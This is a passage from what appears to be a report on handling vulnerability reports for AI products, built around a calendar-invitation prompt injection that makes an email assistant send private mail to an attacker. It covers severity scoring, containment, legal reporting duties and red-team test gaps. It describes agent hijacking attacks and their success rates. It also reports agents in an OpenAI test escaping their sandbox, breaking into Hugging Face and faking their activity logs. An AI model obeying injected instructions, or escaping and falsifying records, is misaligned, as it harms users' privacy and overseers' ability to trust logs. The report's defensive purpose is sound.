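The threshold is also hard to apply because OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of tries. In a test of ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 60% will succeed in fewer than half the tries about once in six tests, and one with a true rate of 30% will succeed in at least half about once in seven. Even the engineers' 20 tries on the calendar flaw don't quite rule out a true rate of 50%, since the interval extends to 52%.

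OpenAI's rule governs what qualifies for its programme, and the company may well fix weaker attacks when it learns of them. But a researcher whose attack works 30% of the time may read the rule and decide not to report the attack, so OpenAI may not learn of it. A researcher might instead keep refining the text until it works more often, which would give OpenAI a stronger demonstration but also make the attack more dangerous.

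Microsoft accepts incomplete reports but pays less for them. *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, written for Microsoft's security response centre, graded reports as low, medium or high quality. A medium grade required a demonstration that worked reliably within a reasonable time, but Microsoft encouraged people to report even without one. Microsoft grades reports submitted since 20 October 2026 only as complete or incomplete. In its Copilot programme, a critical flaw that discloses information earns up to $12,000 with a complete report and $1,200 with an incomplete one. SecurityWeek reported that in an earlier programme for Microsoft's .NET software, which used the same two labels, complete reports included a fully functional exploit and incomplete ones did not.

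Paying a tenth of the reward is a steep reduction, but it still gives researchers some reason to report an attack that works only occasionally. For AI products, this seems better than a fixed threshold. A company could go further and count a report as complete if it includes either a reliable attack or both a conversation identifier and an honest count of attempts.

### Duplicates and AI-written reports

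The company may already know about a flaw it has reproduced. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs could flood a reporting system, and suggested matching them by meaning instead of exact wording. Matching by meaning would catch reworded copies of the calendar attack, but it could also merge reports that should stay separate, such as one about an invitation and another about a shared document containing nearly the same text. If the company then filtered invitations and closed both reports, the attack through documents would still work. The engineers have to determine whether one fix would stop both attacks, which is close to the test the CVE Program uses.

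Duplicate reports are also useful for confirming attacks on AI products, in a way they seldom are elsewhere. If engineers have failed to reproduce an attack, a report from a second person using another account makes the first much more credible. Under a points system that it planned to replace in July 2026, Microsoft gave half the points to the second person to report an unpatched vulnerability and none to later reporters. Whatever it pays for duplicates, a company should record the setup and number of tries in each one before closing it.

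Reports now arrive faster than many teams can test them. In April 2026 CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and other open-source software, warned that AI models generate many convincing but false reports but also let people without expertise find real vulnerabilities. A poor report can take hours or days to evaluate, and reports of serious flaws are mixed in with the poor ones. Some demonstrations do not compile. Others copy a project's code into a separate program and attack the copy, which does not show that the application itself is vulnerable. A similar report about an email assistant would contain a transcript of the model alone obeying instructions in an invitation, with no mailbox to read and no way to send anything.

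GitHub tightened its programme twice in 2026. It first announced that it would consider a report incomplete without a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. It welcomed the use of AI but made the human researcher responsible for checking the results. In July, facing a growing queue, GitHub (2026) introduced a permanent invitation-only tier with faster responses and higher rewards. A critical finding there earns at least $30,000, compared with $10,000 in the public programme. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), public rewards fell by at least half at every severity level. Researchers can qualify for the invitation-only tier with one critical finding, or with as many as seven low-severity ones.

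Some of the extra reports are valid. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The year before, it paid $17 million to 344 researchers (Microsoft, 2025). The number of paid researchers rose by 63%, and spending rose by about 18%.

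eSecurity Planet links a sharp rise in the second half of the year to AI. Microsoft had also begun paying for flaws in more kinds of software, however, and ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes more than 300 additional reports to that change. The figures cover all of Microsoft's products, and they count only the reports that qualified. They therefore say little about how many invalid reports Microsoft's staff had to work through. Small projects can afford far fewer. ITPro also notes that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software tool curl, closed its bounty programme after dozens of reports that showed no concrete vulnerability.

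### How screening loses valid reports

Companies with too many reports have to reject some before anyone tries to reproduce them, and each way of choosing risks rejecting certain kinds of valid report. GitHub's public programme now limits submissions from people whose HackerOne score, which reflects how their earlier reports fared, is too low. Newcomers can submit up to four reports to establish themselves, which should be enough for someone with one solid finding. Four are less likely to be enough for someone whose attack works 30% of the time, because a reviewer who stops after two tries will see both fail in about half of such cases. If the report is then rejected and the researcher's score drops, the next one becomes harder to submit.

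CNCF suggests screening reports with a language model before attempting a full reproduction. The language model compares the report with the project's threat model, a document that sets out what the project protects and from whom, and identifies which protection, if any, the flaw would break. This should quickly remove reports of "attacks" that only an administrator could carry out. It works less well if the threat model is incomplete. Suppose the email company's document lists calendar entries as trusted data. The language model may classify the outsider's flaw as breaking no protection, and the company will lose a report that could have exposed the mistake. CNCF expects threat models to change and asks people who disagree with one to start a discussion, but an outsider can do that only if the company publishes the document.

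In a hypothetical year, the email company receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are real. A quick screen removes 90% of the bad reports and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones, leaving the engineers with 140 reports, 45 of them real. If each reproduction takes four hours, the screen saves 3,440 hours but discards five real vulnerabilities. Few companies would reject that tradeoff, but it is worse than it looks if the five are mostly intermittent or unfamiliar flaws, since the company's own tests are likely to miss those too.

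People whose reports are rejected may also stop cooperating. eSecurity Planet describes a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse, who published working exploits for unpatched flaws and alleged that Microsoft had mishandled reports and withheld payments. These allegations are only one side of the dispute.

The company can check its screen by fully reproducing a random sample of the 860 rejected reports. If it tests 100 and finds none that are real, the 3/n rule implies that up to 3% of the rejected reports, or about 26, could still be real. If only five of the 860 were real, the sample would more likely than not contain none of them. As with reports rejected on scope, the company would learn more by testing those most likely to have been rejected by mistake, such as reports that included a conversation identifier nobody looked up.

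## How serious is the flaw, and what must happen in the first days?

The email company's engineers have seen the assistant leak data in 6 of 20 tries, so they know the calendar flaw is real. They now have to decide whether it can wait until next month or someone must act tonight. Companies usually base that decision on a severity rating.

### How Microsoft rates AI flaws

Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI systems with four ratings: Low, Moderate, Important and Critical. Its staff use the table as a guideline and also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something first, such as click a link, the rating drops to Important.

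For attacks that infer hidden information from a model's answers, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is.

| What the attacker infers | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A hidden attribute of a training record, or the record itself | Important | Moderate | Low |
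| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| The model itself, closely enough to copy it | Critical | Important | Low |

These attacks count only if the attacker can be reasonably confident of the result. Their ratings are not entirely consistent with those for prompt injection. Inferring another user's confidential input is rated Important at most, while a no-click prompt injection that exposes the same text is rated Critical. The prompt injection ratings also ignore how sensitive the data is, so a leaked lunch appointment gets the same rating as a leaked medical letter. This is defensible for an email assistant, because an attacker who can extract one message can probably extract others.

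Microsoft no longer treats extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, as a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced an earlier version of the table, listed prompt extraction among the vulnerability types. A plausible reason is that users can often get a model to repeat its instructions, so companies shouldn't put secrets in them.

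Harmful content gets no severity rating either. Microsoft decides only whether a case is in scope for investigation, based partly on how detailed the answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere. Staff therefore need something other than the table to rank an answer that helps someone make a chemical weapon above one that contains a slur. Anthropic's draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks would fill this gap for one kind of content.

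A coarse scale has practical advantages for a company that handles thousands of reports a year, as Microsoft does. Microsoft is adding automation to check the quality and severity of vulnerabilities while keeping human developers involved, according to its *Strengthening secure software at global scale*.

### Rating the calendar flaw with and without a click

If the assistant reads each new invitation as it arrives, the attack can run while the user is asleep, and the flaw is Critical under Microsoft's table. If the assistant reads an invitation only after the user clicks on it, the flaw is Important, although the attacker gets the same data.

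Many real cases fall between these two. For example, the user might ask the assistant what is on today's calendar, and the assistant comes across the hostile invitation while answering. The user has acted, but the attacker didn't have to arrange it. Since people ask calendar assistants this question every day, the company would be wise to treat the attack as needing no interaction.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of response teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the person scoring a flaw answers eight questions. Four cover where the attack can come from, how complex it is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must take part. The fifth covers whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a change of scope. The last three cover the loss of confidentiality,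 integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and availability.

Each answer has a fixed numerical value. For an attack over the internet that is simple, needs no account and no click, and exposes confidential data without a change of scope, the calculation is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, which is High on the CVSS scale. If a user has to click, the last multiplier in the first line falls from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers the score to 6.5, or Medium. A change of scope requires a different impact formula and raises the total by a further 8%.

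Severity scores involve more judgment than their decimal precision suggests. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the public record of EchoLeak, a flaw that exposed data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government runs, scored it at 7.5. Both judged that the attack was simple, needed no user interaction and caused a high loss of confidentiality, but only Microsoft found a change of scope and a small loss of integrity.

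The next table applies both readings to the calendar flaw.

| Method | No click | One click |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's table for AI systems | Critical | Important |
| CVSS 3.1, with the NVD's reading | 7.5 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |
| CVSS 3.1, with Microsoft's reading | 9.3 (Critical) | 8.2 (High) |

Requiring a user to click lowers a flaw's CVSS score by about one point, while the scorer's interpretation changes it by nearly two. For example, if a company promises to fix every flaw above 9 within a week, whether it meets that deadline could depend on who scored the flaw.

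### Where does the success rate go?

No term in the CVSS formula represents how often an attack works. The nearest is attack complexity, which has only two values. A scorer could choose "high" complexity for the calendar flaw, arguing that the attacker can't control how the model's behaviour varies. If the NVD's other ratings stayed the same, the no-click score would then drop from 7.5 to 5.9. An attack that works 1% of the time and one that works 60% of the time could both get that score.

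Version 4.0, published in 2023, has a separate metric for attacks that may need several launches against the same target. That metric fits the calendar flaw well, but it too has only two values. If a model update raises the success rate from 5% to 50% overnight, the score under either version stays the same until someone notices and scores the flaw again.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Its 2025 draft averages the CVSS base score with a second score for traits of the agent, including its autonomy, memory, access to tools and unpredictable output. Unpredictability therefore raises the AIVSS score, although it may lower a CVSS score. Both approaches are defensible, because unpredictability makes an agent harder to defend but can also make an attack harder to use. Averaging can also make a serious flaw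 look milder. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 in an agent that scores 5 comes out at about 7.2, before the draft's adjustment for how far attackers have developed the exploit.

The simplest remedy is to write the success rate next to the severity rating, such as "Critical, 6 of 20 tries". The company can then decide how much the rate matters for this flaw. Here it should matter little, since an attacker can send more invitations.

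Severity also leaves out whether anyone is using the attack, which CISA lists separately in the EchoLeak record. Three days after publication, CISA noted no known exploitation, but also that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. For the email company, the exploitation entry is the most likely to change in the coming days.

### Containing the flaw without losing the evidence

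AI companies publish little about how they handle the first hours after confirming a flaw, so most of what follows is inference from how the email assistant works.

Before anyone changes the assistant, an engineer takes a few minutes to save the model version, the system prompt, the filter settings and the list of tools it could use. Otherwise the containment measure may destroy the only configuration in which the attack works, and nobody will be able to test whether the eventual fix stops it. The engineer also suspends routine log deletion.

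The company can then contain the flaw in several ways:

- Switching off calendar access stops the attack completely, but every customer loses the feature.
- Ignoring invitations from strangers preserves most of the feature. It does not stop an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account.
- Requiring approval for messages to new addresses blocks the exit, whatever the invitation says. It may miss other exits, such as a reply to the invitation itself.
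- Filtering out the reporter's wording is quick but stops only that wording.

For the version of the attack that needs no click, it seems best to block the path by which data leaves the same day and keep the calendar switched off until the block works. Code can enforce the approval step regardless of what the model decides, so a few tests should show whether it holds. A filter or an extra instruction to the model needs more tests because it may only make the attack succeed less often.

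The company may later have to prove what happened, and an agent's own account is weak evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That case is far more extreme than a leaking email assistant, but it takes little effort to guard against false records. The company should log what the assistant reads and sends in a place where the assistant cannot write.

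Outsiders may demand much more than logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve evidence, including pre-release models, safety policies and testing procedures, and warned that it could face sanctions otherwise, according to Forkast. A company that saves only its server logs could therefore discard the records of what its red team tested and when.

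### Has anyone already used it?

Searching the logs is the most important early step because it can reveal that someone has already exploited the flaw. Exploitation changes how quickly the company must act, whom it must tell, and whether the reporter's silence still protects anyone.

The engineers would do better to search for the sequence of events than for the reporter's text, because searching for the text would find only people who used the same words. In that sequence, the assistant reads an invitation from outside the company and soon afterwards sends data to an address that the user has never written to. The engineers can check the query against the reporter's ten tries. If it doesn't find the three that succeeded, it is faulty, and an empty result is not evidence that nobody else exploited the flaw.

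The search should also cover failed attacks. If the attack works 30% of the time, someone who tried it three times had a 34% chance of causing no leak, in which case a search for leaks would miss them. A search for invitations that contain instructions to the assistant could find all three attempts. Such attempts show that somebody else knows about the flaw, which is a good reason to shorten every deadline.

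Even a well-designed search can cover only the logs that exist. Suppose the calendar feature has been live for 300 days and the company keeps logs for 90. The search then covers less than a third of the period in which someone could have used the attack. If it finds nothing, the company can honestly tell customers that it found no sign of exploitation in the past 90 days, but not that nobody exploited the flaw.

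While some engineers search the logs, others can look for the same flaw elsewhere. They would list every product that reads invitations or uses the same tool to send messages, including previews and versions sold under a partner's name. Leaving this until later is risky. PromptArmor got files out of Anthropic's Cowork by much the same route that Rehberger had reported in another Anthropic product. If the weakness lies in a supplier's model or component, the company should tell the supplier.

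### Agreeing on a publication date

The reporter will want to know when they can publish. Common reference points for ordinary software are 45 days (the default at the CERT Coordination Center) and 90 days (the default at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software). One usual reason to wait is that customers need time to install a patch. The operator of a hosted service can change it for everyone at once, so the email company could agree to a shorter period if its containment measure works.

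If the fix only lowers the success rate, the company and the reporter could agree to publish a description of the flaw on a fixed date and withhold the exact text of the attack for longer. They should also agree on what happens if the log search finds a real attack. Secrecy would then mostly keep customers uninformed, so both sides would have good reason to publish earlier.

### When does a hosted service get a CVE?

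People once associated CVE identifiers mainly with software that customers install, since those customers need to know which version to replace. The CVE Program now also accepts vulnerabilities in hosted services. Its rules advise vendors to assign an identifier when a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or when people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. The calendar flaw arguably meets both conditions, because customers may want to check what the assistant has sent from their accounts.

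For example, Microsoft reserved EchoLeak's CVE identifier on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June, 63 days later, according to GCVE. The record is tagged "exclusively hosted service", meaning the affected product runs only on the vendor's servers. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Under that policy, the no-click calendar flaw would get an identifier and the one-click version might not, so a severity rating can also determine what the public learns.

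Some of the information attached to a CVE makes little sense for hosted products. EPSS, an automated forecast that helps customers decide what to patch, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026 it gave EchoLeak about 7%, higher than for 94% of other CVEs. But Microsoft had fixed the service before it published the record, so customers had nothing to patch. For them, the useful parts of such a record are the dates and a plain account of what data was at risk.

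### Which laws require a report?

Several laws require companies to tell governments about serious problems with their products. An outsider's report of a flaw is not enough to trigger any of the duties in this table, which is current as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours |
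| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | A serious incident | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of those models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

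The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products released earlier. Many AI services fall outside them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the European Commission's July 2026 guidance includes browser extensions and apps that users install, but generally excludes web applications used only through a browser. The act would therefore cover the email assistant if it were a phone app, but not if it were a website. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that the act also covers cloud processing that an app needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed and developed that processing or was responsible for its development.

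The act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). A researcher's test of the calendar flaw on their own account does not count. A hostile invitation that the assistant ignored probably doesn't either, but a single confirmed theft of a customer's mail would.

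If the log search confirms a theft at nine on Monday morning, the company has until nine on Tuesday to send an early warning and until nine on Thursday to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA runs the platform where companies file all of these reports and passes them to the national response teams concerned.

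The company must also tell affected users and explain how they can protect themselves, although the act sets no fixed deadline for this. According to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), reports to authorities usually stay confidential, but a national response team can inform users itself if the manufacturer is too slow. For now, the reporting rules don't strictly oblige a company to fix what it reports, but duties to address vulnerabilities through security updates begin in December 2027.

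The clock starts when a company becomes aware of exploitation, so a company that never searches its logs may never have to report. EU law somewhat limits this incentive not to look. Orrick notes that the Commission wants companies to interpret "becoming aware" in line with the guidelines on personal data breaches, which allow a short investigation before the clock starts but expect the investigation to begin promptly. Stolen mail will also usually contain personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has its own 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches that put people at risk. That rule applies whether the assistant is an app or a website.

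If the search finds nothing, the company can still report the flaw voluntarily through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which accepts such reports from anyone. Few companies are likely to tell several governments at once about an unfixed flaw, but a company might have reason to if it suspects other vendors have the same problem.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under existing EU product laws. Pinsent Masons named incident reporting among the rules that lawmakers had agreed to delay. An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk even once the rules apply.

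The duties for general-purpose models took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025, as Cooley notes. Under Article 55 of the act, developers whose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A large leak of private mail might qualify as such a breach, but an unexploited flaw would not. If the email company rents its model, the duty normally falls on the model's developer, who may not learn of the incident unless the email company reports it.

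**California's SB 53.** This law has applied since January 2026 and has a much higher threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
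- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The calendar flaw would fall far short of what SB 53 requires developers to report, even if attackers had used it against thousands of people. The law's first item is also surprisingly narrow. It requires a developer to report stolen model weights only if somebody is hurt, while Microsoft's table rates the copying of a confidential model as Critical.

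The Hugging Face break-in happened within the law's first year, but a state official told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points to the law's focus on death, injury and catastrophic harm, and its exclusion of the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

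Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the California governor's emergency services office, through a confidential portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymised annual summaries, so outsiders may learn how often developers report such incidents.

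## Should the company's own tests have caught it?

Once the email company has contained the calendar flaw and searched its logs, its engineers can ask why the company hadn't fixed the flaw before an outsider reported it. If nobody had tested invitations, somebody needs to write tests for them. But if the red team had reported the flaw months earlier and a manager had postponed the fix, more tests would only find a flaw the company already knew about.

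General software guidance recommends parts of such an inquiry. *Root cause analysis* in P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risks, includes an assessment question about how a vulnerability "escaped vulnerability detection efforts" and reached production. *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft framework from the US standards agency NIST, recommends finding the root cause of each vulnerability. Neither explains how to do this for a product that behaves differently from one try to the next. The procedure below is this report's own, drawing on both documents and on research into testing agents.

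### Rebuilding the test

The reviewers first search old tickets for the flaw, which takes minutes and may answer the question. If they find nothing, they recover the tests as they stood when the flaw first reached customers. For the calendar flaw, that means the tests for the release that added calendar access, which came after the assistant's launch. The reviewers need the attack texts, the number of tries, the settings, the rule for judging whether an attack succeeded, and the results. Today's tests are a poor substitute because someone may have recently added a calendar invitation to them.

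Companies can make this easier in advance. NIST recommends archiving each release so that developers can analyse vulnerabilities found later. For an AI product, the archive would have to include the same configuration details that engineers save before containing a flaw, and it makes sense to keep the tests with them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions for planning and documenting a red-team exercise, including why the team prioritised one vulnerability over others. If the team wrote down its answer at the time, reviewers can tell whether it left something out deliberately or by mistake.

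Next, the reviewers run the old tests on the release build, without the new attack, and compare the results with the original ones to check that they have rebuilt the system correctly. If 2 of 200 hostile emails succeeded at release and 3 of 200 succeed now, the rebuilt assistant probably behaves like the original. If 40 succeed, the reviewers need to find out what is different before going further.

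They then run the outsider's attack through the same harness, the program that fills a test mailbox, delivers the attack, starts the assistant and grades the outcome. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates are only as good as the measurements behind them. The outsider's success rate of 3 in 10 could differ from the red team's 1% because the two used different attacks, different mailboxes or different definitions of success.

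The email company's test harness can't deliver invitations, so its tests couldn't have caught an attack sent in one. The reviewers can learn more by adding that ability and also pasting the outsider's text into an ordinary email. Suppose they try each 50 times, and 15 invitations leak data but only one email does. Then the email defences work, but invitations bypass them. If 14 of the emails had leaked data too, the red team's email attacks would also have been too weak, and the company would need to strengthen them as well as test invitations.

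In less obvious cases, the reviewers compare the old test with the outsider's attack by changing one thing at a time: the route, the wording, the settings, the number of tries or the grading rule. The change that turns a pass into a failure is the most likely reason the test missed the problem. Each comparison needs enough tries to tell a real difference from chance.

### When the old model no longer exists

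A supplier may withdraw the model that a company rents from it. Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, notes that this has already happened to developers who built closely around a single model.

Without the model, reviewers can still check the old tests to see whether anyone tried invitations, and the deployment records to see whether the test settings matched those in production. If the company kept transcripts, a person can grade them again and look for successes that the grader missed. But nobody can measure whether stronger wording or more tries would have exposed the flaw at the time.

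When the original version is no longer available, the closest surviving version is the best substitute, provided the reviewers label the result as an approximation. If the attack works on both an earlier and a later version, it probably worked on the missing one. A failed attack on the current model is much weaker evidence that the missing version would have resisted it, because models can change a great deal between versions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST, found that the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks far better than its predecessor. A reviewer who tried those attacks only on the newer version would have underestimated how vulnerable the older one was.

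Losing a system prompt or filter setting is less serious if the company still has the model, because the reviewers can try several plausible settings and report the range of results. If they still can't tell why the tests missed the flaw, they should record the cause as unknown and have someone start archiving releases.

### Eight reasons for a miss

The next table is a working classification devised for this report, and companies may divide the cases differently. A flaw can have several causes, and reviewers should record each one because the remedies differ.

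| Reason | Typical evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested this part of the product | No test delivers content by this route | Add the route and look for other untested ones |
| The attack type was missing | Tests use the route but never attempt this kind of harm | Add the attack type on every relevant route |
| Testers used only weaker variants | The old attacks fail in the same test in which the new one succeeds | Develop attacks against the current defences |
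| The test setting differed from production | The attack works only with production settings | Match production and repeat earlier tests that passed |
| Testers ran too few tries | The old test exposes the flaw when someone repeats it more often | Increase the tries, starting with the most harmful outcomes |
| The grader missed a success | A transcript marked as a pass contains a leak | Correct the grader and regrade old results |
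| The company had found the flaw but left it unfixed | An earlier ticket describes it | Review the decision to wait |
| No reasonable test would have found it | The other explanations fail, and the test would have cost too much for the likely benefit | Record the reasoning and limit the damage such an attack can do |

CAISI's work on agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against agents, illustrates several of these. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that tests agents in simulated workplaces. The framework had no scenarios in which an attacker ran code on the user's computer, stole data in bulk or sent personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI added all three types of attack, and they often succeeded. It also fixed bugs in the existing scenarios, which suggests that even a widely used test may need checking.

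CAISI then worked with red teamers from Britain's AI Security Institute to write stronger attacks for the new Claude model. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81%. The teams developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so they probably hadn't just tailored the wording to the test. A company that ran only the older attacks would have badly overestimated its defences.

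Repeated tries also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had worked 57% of the time and each try had been independent, 25 tries would have brought the rate to almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have worked very rarely, if ever. More tries help with attacks that work intermittently, but testers have to replace an attack that never works with a better one.

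Test settings differ from production often enough that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises many current approaches for focusing too narrowly on models. Part of the reason may be how companies divide the work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature review of 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the conventional teams attacked an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported exploiting the ordinary software around the model. Exploiting the calendar flaw requires both, because the attacker has to influence the model and then get data out through a permissive sending rule.

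A company's tests can miss a data leak if the grader checks only the assistant's reply. An assistant asked about the day's calendar might list the meetings correctly while also sending the user's data to a stranger, so the grader has to check outgoing messages too. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan in which people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing, and they succeeded against all 13 models.

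If the company had already found the flaw, its tests worked, and any mistake was in how it prioritised the fix. The reviewers should ask who decided to wait, how serious they thought the flaw was, and whether anything has changed since, such as a new feature that gives the assistant more data to leak. NIST recommends periodically reviewing decisions to accept a risk. If the reviewers treated the case as a gap in test coverage, the red team would get more work and nobody would examine the decision to wait.

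Anthropic's Cowork is probably an example, since Anthropic already knew about Rehberger's very similar attack when it released the product. Its internal tests may also have had gaps, but the company would have learned little from better ones.

A company should treat a vulnerability as already known only if an earlier ticket described it specifically enough for an engineer to have fixed it. Managers may be tempted to call an embarrassing miss a known issue just because everyone in the field knows that models confuse data with instructions.

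### What does "should have" mean?

The last reason in the table depends on what counts as a reasonable test. There is no agreed standard, so the one proposed here is based on what was publicly known at release, what the company's threat model covered, what the test would have cost, and how much harm the flaw could do.

Public knowledge matters most when researchers have already attacked a similar product in the same way, but it can still matter when the exact attack is new. CAISI's January 2025 article named emails, files and websites as places where an attacker could hide instructions. A company releasing an agent after that date had good reason to test how it handled any content that strangers could get it to read.

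If the threat model lists a danger that nobody tested, the company's tests should have caught it. If the threat model omits the danger, the reviewers have to ask whether the omission was reasonable. Otherwise, the company could excuse any miss by writing a short threat model. For example, in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), IBM researchers broke into two proprietary agents and then asked the developers what protections they had put in place. One agent read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. Its developers assumed that a user who tagged a report for the agent had consented to anything the agent then did. An attacker could hide instructions in the report where the user wouldn't see them, but the developers' assumption had ruled out this attack before anyone considered testing for it.

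Whether a company should have run a test depends on both the test's cost and the harm it could prevent. An expensive test may be reasonable for an agent that can transfer money but excessive for one that suggests recipes. As testing gets cheaper, it becomes reasonable to expect more of it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, explains that new products and capabilities made fully manual testing impractical, so the team turned to automation. A company with an automated harness has less excuse for not testing an attack route than one whose staff must type every attack by hand.

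In the running example, the assistant read only email at launch, and the red team tested hostile text in email bodies. The company added calendar invitations after the CAISI article, and nobody extended the tests. The vulnerability didn't exist at launch, so the question is whether the company should have tested invitations before it released the calendar feature.

The company's own tests should have caught the vulnerability. Hostile instructions in emails were already a well-known danger, and an invitation is another message that a stranger can send. If the threat model omitted invitations, the company had no good reason for that, and it risked the loss of customers' private data.

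The test would also have taken little work. Suppose an engineer needed two days to make the harness deliver invitations, and the red team then tried each of its 40 existing attack texts 20 times. Those 800 tries could run overnight on several machines. Even if the texts worked only 2% of the time on average, far less often than the outsider's, they would produce about 16 leaks.

The company's tests missed the vulnerability mainly because no rule required new tests when the assistant gained a new source of text, and less because the red team lacked imagination. NIST recommends reviewing a third-party component again before using it in a substantially different way, and the same reasoning applies to an assistant that gains access to a calendar. Eykholt and colleagues found a similar mistake in the GitHub agent. Its developers trusted cloud infrastructure that had previously hosted ordinary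 applications, but the monitoring there did not flag the agent's malicious actions because they came from a trusted internal service.

A company could be excused for missing a different calendar flaw. If an attack worked once in 5,000 tries, testers would need about 15,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. At five minutes each, that is 1,250 hours of machine time to test one wording of the attack on one route. Few companies would consider that reasonable for an email assistant unless they had some reason to suspect that wording.

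A successful attack therefore proves little by itself about whether the company's tests were adequate. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which analyses the Gray Swan contest, reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants. With that much effort, somebody will usually find an attack that works, and no company can try every possible wording. But CAISI also reports that some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Once such a family is public, a company can reasonably be expected to test for it.

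### Judging a decision after the fact

Anyone who applies this standard already knows that the invitation attack worked, so hindsight bias makes it seem more predictable than it was.

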